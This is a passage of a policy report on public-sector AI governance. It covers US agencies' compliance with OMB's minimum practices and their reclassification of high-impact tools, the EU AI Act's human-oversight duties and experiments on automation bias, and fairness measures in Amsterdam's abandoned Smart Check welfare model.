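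Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum duration or number of users.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had a poor record with earlier requirements of this kind. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) could confirm from public records that the government had implemented only some of 45 federal AI requirements, fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies they studied had published no inventory of their AI uses. Agencies may have done work that they never published. Compliance with paperwork later improved. By October 2024, 86 percent of large agencies had filed plans or statements under the Biden memo, according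 to a white paper from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by an earlier order had published the plans it required.

The task was also growing, as agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about their high-impact uses. The table combines the agencies' replies with their updated inventories.

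| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; the inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
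| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; reported a waiver at Los Alamos |
| General Services Administration | Said it had ended no uses for non-compliance; published an inventory without risk levels |
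| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

The State Department's missing information on appeals might be defensible, because the memo requires appeals only "when appropriate". The memo doesn't limit the requirement for an independent review in this way, so if NASA's system was already in use, NASA had to get a waiver or stop using it. The Environmental Protection Agency said it was still checking its uses and would take any corrective action needed.

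Homeland Security had the most contentious systems of the departments that posted nothing. In January it had listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but eight months later ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had not finished the impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. The department was in a partial shutdown when the deadline passed, though it had known the date for a year.

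### Complying, stopping, waiving and reclassifying

An agency could meet the deadline in several ways, which give outsiders different evidence of compliance. Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence because it completed the entries for many systems and withdrew four from use. The entries show that staff recorded the required work, but not whether the tests were good or the results justified continued use. The deadline also may not be why the department withdrew the four systems.

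Homeland Security later retired Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes a researcher's guess that the tool had not helped as intended. In that case, ICE might have dropped it even without a memo requiring minimum practices. Retiring a system protects people from it whatever the reason, but unless the agency explains which requirement the system could not meet, the retirement doesn't show that the rule worked.

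Waivers should be the most informative, since they record which safeguard is missing and why, but agencies hardly used them. The Department of Energy's waiver covered the independent review of a search tool at Los Alamos that the department had classified as not high-impact. Such a tool does not need a waiver, so either the classification was wrong or the waiver was unnecessary. The scarcity of waivers could mean that most agencies met the requirements. But an official who doubts that a system can comply has an incentive to question whether it is high-impact before requesting a waiver, because an agency that reclassifies a system no longer has to follow any of the seven practices and never has to renew the decision.

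Homeland Security's inventory of July 2026, more than three months late, shows that an agency can reclassify a tool and disclose little about it. The department had filled in most of the missing safeguards for its high-impact uses. But the border agency moved a tool for checking travellers' identities out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and erased its earlier entries on safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". The department did explain why it had downgraded a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport screening tool into the high-impact category.

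ICE used the pilot exemption in a similar way. It relabelled a tool that captures and analyses number plates as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". A working system can undergo a limited trial, but ICE did not explain how it had limited this one.

Some agencies missed the deadline and kept using their AI systems. The memo sets no penalty for this, and OMB can ask an agency for its records but doesn't have to publish what it finds. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had still failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

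### When reclassification is correct

Many reclassifications may be right. An office assistant like Copilot drafts emails and summarises documents, and treating every such use as high-impact would take staff away from reviewing systems that identify suspects or read scans. The presumed categories are broad by design, and the memo accounts for uses within them that do not meet the definition. An official who marks a system as high-impact out of caution should be able to correct the classification after learning how people use it.

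A system can also change. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services listed a tool that read reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which reports to handle first. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that a similar entry for 2025 covers only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the tool no longer influences the order in which staff handle the reports, a lower classification is reasonable, though an extraction error could still delay help for a child.

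Health and Human Services classified just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59 percent at Veterans Affairs, 36 percent at Justice and 23 percent at Homeland Security. Some of that gap must come from differences in the departments' work, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and uses AI to help read their scans. But Health and Human Services also deals with health, as well as vulnerable children, and its published reasons for reclassifying systems run to about two sentences, which is too little for an outsider to judge whether the decisions were correct or just convenient.

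The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gives the fullest defence of reclassification. Its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), issued in August after consultation with OMB, applies the "principal basis" test to hiring tools. OPM argues that an AI summary of a job application is generally not a principal basis if an official reviews the whole file, decides on that evidence, and would reach the same result from the source documents. If officials merely approve the tool's output, the use is high-impact. OPM extends the argument to tools that score and rank candidates, provided that an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the candidate's own answers.

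This is a better test than asking whether a person signs off, and OPM supplies a form for agencies to record the facts behind their decision. OPM's post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says the agency issued the guidance because agencies were being "overly cautious", and puts the average time to hire at 87 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to their result for applicant screening. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards. OMB's description of AI risk supports his objection because it includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision.

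OPM's test is also partly circular. A use is exempt from the minimum practices if human review is truly independent, but an agency would find out whether it is through testing, training and monitoring, which are among those practices. OPM partly addresses this by calling for sampling and quality checks, and by telling agencies to revisit a decision if audits show that the review isn't working. Simple arithmetic would expose some weak claims of independent review. If a tool recommends rejecting 700 of 1,000 applicants and an official spends 20 hours reviewing those recommendations, the official has about 1.7 minutes for each file, which is hardly enough to read a CV, let alone the whole application.

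Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can challenge a classification from outside the programme. The Small Business Administration's inspector general did so in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had left a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. Managers said the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, because OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes fraud detection in government services. Managers could have sought the pilot exemption, but that would have required a certificate from the chief AI officer and a limit on the trial. The agency accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

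Even if an agency is right to reclassify a tool as low-impact because staff check its output independently, losing those staff could make the tool high-impact without any change to the software. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an Agriculture Department IT official no longer thought the department could keep a person involved.

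## The EU's human oversight duty and the experiments on human reviewers

A US agency can take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category by showing that an official reviews its output independently. By contrast, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight for every high-risk system, and a system with that oversight still counts as high-risk. The Act also describes what the person overseeing a system must be able to do, which the OECD and UNESCO principles leave open. Human review protects people only if reviewers notice when a system is wrong. Researchers have tested whether they do, with mostly discouraging results.

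### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it is a product such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check the product. The second is that its use is on a list covering eight areas, including policing, border control, education and jobs. Listed uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy or eligible for essential public benefits.

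The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how to read the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for comment in May. A system's classification depends on the purpose intended by its provider, usually the company that develops it. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so it does not change the classification. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising the system for them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

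A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category if its task is one of these:

- a narrow procedural step, such as filing documents in fixed folders
- improving work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, as long as nobody changes a completed assessment without proper human review
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions

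The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A tool that files visa documents under headings such as "travel itinerary" can qualify, but not if it also labels some of them as less useful. A tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision. No exception covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or economic situation. This excludes practically any system that scores individual borrowers.

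The benefits office's ranking tool is harder to classify because it evaluates people who apply for benefits, but the Commission reads the Act as generally leaving fraud detection outside the high-risk category. The US memo presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-risk.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand this documentation, overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. This is better than the American arrangement, under which Homeland Security could downgrade a tool without giving a reason. But in July 2026 lawmakers weakened the EU arrangement by removing the provider's short summary of its grounds from the database entry, so outsiders will be able to see which exception a provider used but not why it thought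 the exception applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in full.

### What the overseer and the organisation must do

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

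- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The article's only number applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

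Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system has become dangerous, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell people when a high-risk system on the list helps to make a decision about them.

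Article 27 adds an assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must complete one before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the list. So must lenders that use AI to score individuals, and life and health insurers that use it to set prices or assess risks. The deployer describes who could be harmed, how oversight will work, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It sends the results to a national authority but does not have to wait for approval. Under the 2026 amendments, it can refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

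Most of these duties concern what overseers are able to do, and none sets a minimum success rate. A bank could train its loan officers, give them an override button and a clear mandate, and reasonably argue that it complies even if they miss most of the system's errors. A regulator might reply that such oversight is not "effective", and the Act does not settle who would be right.

### The new dates and the missing standards

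These duties were originally set to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market or in use before the new dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never have to give applicants the oversight required for a new system a month later.

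Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. But the standards are late, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, gives as one reason for the postponement. It also directs the Commission to request the necessary standards without undue delay. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. Separate guidelines will cover the requirements themselves, including those in Articles 14 and 26.

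Until those arrive, a deployer has to work out how much time a reviewer needs and what counts as competence. Under the amendments, organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter training requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains.

### A checklist for a loan officer

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, turned human oversight into a checklist of about 40 items. EU institutions can use the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* to assess themselves, but it is not a test of legal compliance. Most of its items would also suit a bank, though it does not bind banks.

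In an invented example, a bank uses AI to recommend approving or refusing each personal loan application. A loan officer reviews 60 recommendations in a 7.5-hour shift and can override any of them. The table applies eight of the items to her work.

| Checklist item | What the bank can verify | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training includes known failures | Course material and attendance | Whether she would recognise a new kind of failure |
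| Her task description says she can override | The document | Little |
| Each shift has a maximum workload | The quota and shift records | Whether 60 files are too many |
| She gets plain-language reasons for each recommendation | A sample of files | Whether the reasons help her find mistakes |
| She can halt the system without reprisal | The written procedure | Whether she believes it |
| Two people independently review high-impact decisions | Separate entries in the log | Which loans are high-impact |
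| The bank records and analyses every override | The override log | Whether the analysis is any good |
| The bank plants errors and measures her response | Her accuracy and speed | What accuracy is good enough |

The bank can easily prove that it has a quota, but that doesn't show the quota is right. A quota of 60 files leaves the officer seven and a half minutes for each, with no breaks. That might be plenty for a small loan to a salaried employee but far too little for a self-employed applicant with three sources of income. Like the US minimum practices, the checklist lets the institution set the thresholds. Even its 10 percent sampling rate for auditing decisions is only an example.

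The checklist does contain one ground for refusal. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, because this is a sign of bad design. The advice is sound, but a bank would struggle to apply it using the override rate alone. If the officer overrides 3 of her 60 recommendations, the system may be right 95 percent of the time, or she may be accepting nearly all of them without proper review. An earlier EDPS report on which the checklist draws, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes the same ambiguity in Spain. Outside auditors found that police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases.

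To tell the two explanations apart, the bank needs cases where it already knows the right answer, which it can create by planting errors. Airport software has long done something similar by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then telling the screener whether she caught them. The bank would have to use invented applications, or step in before a planted error reached a real customer. Planting errors comes closer than anything else in the table to testing whether oversight works.

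### Experiments on recruiters, bankers and doctors

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest experiments on this question. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had played applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" AI used neither.

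Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone, with the fair AI, or with the generic AI. They earned more if the people they chose performed well. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more sceptical, since they followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

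But these professionals gave the AI's recommendations little weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and no automation bias. Apparently, reviewers can ignore most of what a system recommends and still let its bias affect their decisions.

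One weakness of the experiment is that most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one, and they faced no complaints or lawsuits for accepting biased advice. But real employers can create a similar conflict between incentives and fairness. The 13 professionals who were interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

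Doctors have deferred much more. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers dropped from 82 to 46 percent. The experiment included more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real system. That might have made the readers more suspicious than usual, so the effect could be larger in practice.

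Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake, according to a review of earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A loan officer who reads only the refusals would make an error of omission on every loan the system wrongly approved. The X-ray and mammogram tests can measure both kinds of error, but an override log will not reveal either.

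The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested for data. They corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra work, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer.

Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts work on tasks that match their jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine had used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the three studies that found it under similar conditions found much weaker effects. Results from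 online workers may therefore not apply to loan officers. This offers little reassurance, though, because the radiologists were also experts, on a task close to their own.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

A reviewer can also do harm by overriding a system that was right. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

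The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with current systems. If the pattern holds, though, reviewers will find it harder to improve accuracy as AI gets better.

Suppose the bank tests the loan officer on 400 applications, and the system is wrong about 40 of them, the same share as in normal use. She corrects 24 of those errors but also overrides 30 of the 360 recommendations that were right. The bank now has 46 errors, 16 that she missed and 30 that she introduced, compared with 40 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

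The draft rule for the benefits office in the first section required investigators to catch at least 80 percent of planted errors. An investigator could pass that test by rejecting almost every flag. A better rule would also limit how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, or compare the final results with and without human review. It might also give some errors more weight than others, since the bank may decide that wrongly refusing a loan is worse than wrongly granting one, or the reverse. There is little evidence on which to base such a rule for fairness. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions by people, by AI and by both together.

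### What reduces automation bias

The most direct remedy is to have people decide before they see the system's output. In earlier experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool*, this reduced over-reliance, and the EDPS suggests that auditors check whether it would help. But it takes more time. If the loan officer needs 15 minutes to assess a file from scratch, she can handle 30 a day instead of 60, and the bank loses much of what it hoped to gain from the system. The bank could use the method only for large loans, a random sample, or applications where the system's confidence is low.

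Explanations are a less reliable remedy. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easier to check than to work out alone. If the loan officer learns that the system read the applicant's income as 1,900 euros a month, she can compare the figure with a payslip. Learning only that income counted against the applicant gives her nothing to check, though it may well make the recommendation more convincing.

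Training helps more when it includes the system's actual failures. The design of the screen also matters, given the labelling experiment's findings on effort. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a written justification, the bank discourages its officers from disagreeing. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that imbalance but take some extra time.

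But none of this will help a reviewer whose managers don't want her to intervene. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different kinds of support. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because they had volume targets. The staff in both cases were doing what their organisations rewarded, so calling these failures automation bias would be misleading.

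### Green's argument and the replies to it

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and raised two objections. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In a 2019 experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score for defendants awaiting trial made less accurate predictions than the score did alone. The second is that the policies give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can defend a tool that would be unacceptable on its own by pointing to the official who reviews it, and can blame that official when the tool fails.

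Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Walter (2023) drew a similar conclusion about the AI Act proposal in a brief for the German economic research institute ZEW. If tests show that oversight fails to prevent harm, or adds to it, nobody should rely on it.

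This would mean the bank could not cite the loan officer as a safeguard until it had shown that she was one. Without that evidence, the bank could use the scoring system only if it was good enough without her.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, with suitable data and risk management. The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight cannot make up for a fundamentally flawed system. In principle, these other requirements are a good defence of the oversight duty, but they also depend on standards that are late. If the accuracy requirement has no agreed threshold either, a deployer will still be tempted to rely on the reviewer.

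Another defence of human oversight is that it serves purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, connects it with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing discrimination. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied automated lending, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. An applicant who missed two payments while in hospital may reasonably want to explain that to a person, and no test with planted errors would measure the value of that conversation to her. This defence supports letting applicants talk to someone when they dispute a decision, but it is a much weaker reason for having an officer spend seven minutes on every file, including those of applicants the officer will never meet.

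Others reply that oversight fails because institutions set it up badly, and that institutions can fix this. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also discusses Johann Laux's proposal to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Institutions would rotate overseers, have several people decide together, let affected people go to court, and publish tests of how well the oversight performs.

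Laux's proposal is close to Green's because both want evidence that oversight works. They differ mainly on whether an institution must have that evidence before it starts using the system. Green seems right to require it beforehand for ordinary errors, since a bank could use invented applications to test in a few weeks whether reviewers catch them. His demand is harder to meet for rare failures. If a scoring system makes a particular serious mistake once in 10,000 loans, the bank may not know to include it in the test, and a reviewer who catches every familiar error could still miss it.

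The EU could partly implement Green's proposal without changing the law again. Article 27 already requires lenders and public bodies to describe their oversight in an assessment before they first use a system, and the Commission's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire for it. The Office could include questions about what share of planted errors the reviewers caught and how many correct outputs they overturned.

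## Fairness tests in Amsterdam's welfare office and New York City's hiring law

Fairness is harder to test than a loan officer's ability to catch planted errors, where the bank knows the right answers. Two people can agree about every mistake a system makes and still disagree about whether it treats two groups equally, because there are several ways to compare the mistakes. Amsterdam and New York City each chose one comparison and expressed it as a number. Amsterdam used its number to judge a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and abandoned the model in 2023. New York City requires employers to publish a number for their hiring tools but lets them keep using a tool regardless of the result.

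### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes any that look suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

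The fullest account comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center carries their main article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly.

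Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that staff could understand, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry, one employee would then check whether the application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff also had training and instructions meant to limit automation bias.

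The weak point was the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. The model learned to predict which cases earlier investigators had considered worth investigating, a label the city admitted was subjective. More than half of the training cases had this label, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

### Four measures of the same model

To test for bias, the city compared the model's mistakes across groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first version of Smart Check:

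| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does the model wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants with nothing to investigate does the model wrongly flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

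The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do real harm and that every group should carry the same burden of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive share makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was innocent and could be flagged by mistake. Non-Dutch people were about 29 percent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged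 when measured against all applicants, and 70 percent more likely when measured against innocent applicants only.

An innocent applicant would probably care more about the second figure.

### Why the measures conflict

Better engineering could not have made Smart Check equal on all four measures. In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, its precision (the share of flagged people who are true cases) is 60 percent, and it misses 40 percent of the true cases. The groups differ only in how many true cases they have.

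| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 100 |
| True cases the model finds | 180 | 60 |
| People it flags | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 40 |
| People with nothing wrong | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and a guilty person has the same chance of escaping notice. Yet an innocent person in group A is nearly four times as likely to face an investigation. The general relationship, with *p* as the share of true cases in a group, is:

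false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are equal in both groups, only *p* can make the false positive rates differ. They must differ whenever *p* does, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never finds a true case.

The institution could equalize the false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. Suppose it flags more people in group B until it wrongly flags 17.1 percent of the innocent people there, as it does in group A, without finding any more true cases. That adds about 114 wrongful investigations, cuts the precision for group B to 28 percent, and helps nobody in group A. Raising the threshold for group A would spare some innocent people, but the model would miss more of that group's true cases.

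Lighthouse Reports concludes that when the groups' true rates differ, reducing bias on the false positive rate always increases it on another measure. That is slightly stronger than the arithmetic supports. A model can't be equal on all the measures at once in this case, but a badly built one can improve on several of them before reducing bias on one increases it on another.

An institution therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, how large a gap to accept, which groups to compare, and whether to compare the model with perfect equality or with the people who do the job now. Even the share of true cases in each group is open to dispute when it comes from old investigations. If caseworkers were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the data would show more true cases among migrants than there were.

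### How the city corrected the model

In 2022 Amsterdam ran its Smart Check model on welfare applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

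The city also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Without such figures for its investigators, the benefits office in the earlier example could not have known whether its tool would reduce bias or increase it.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had been worth investigating, the team gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who had not been worth investigating. This weakened the link in the training data between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and errors. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups were almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20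 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city could not have noticed the effect on parents because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic makes the groups smaller, until they are too small to test.

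### What the pilot showed and why the city stopped

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

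The model probably flagged so many cases because its threshold was too low for a model trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the same pilot more favourably. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which is a reason to give its figures more weight. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If they didn't, any comparison with the old method depends on applications from another period.

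"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women. That is 22 percent more women than men, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, the percentage gap would be the same, but chance would be a poor explanation for it.

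Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although the project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He later told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The council agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

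The city required that it be able to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which no sample of 1,600 applications could do, and neither could the caseworkers. A numerical limit might have led to a different decision. If the city had applied the benefits office's limit of 1.25 to its own measure, the first model would have failed on nationality, but the pilot's gap of 1.22 between women and men would have passed. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants might still have led to refusal.

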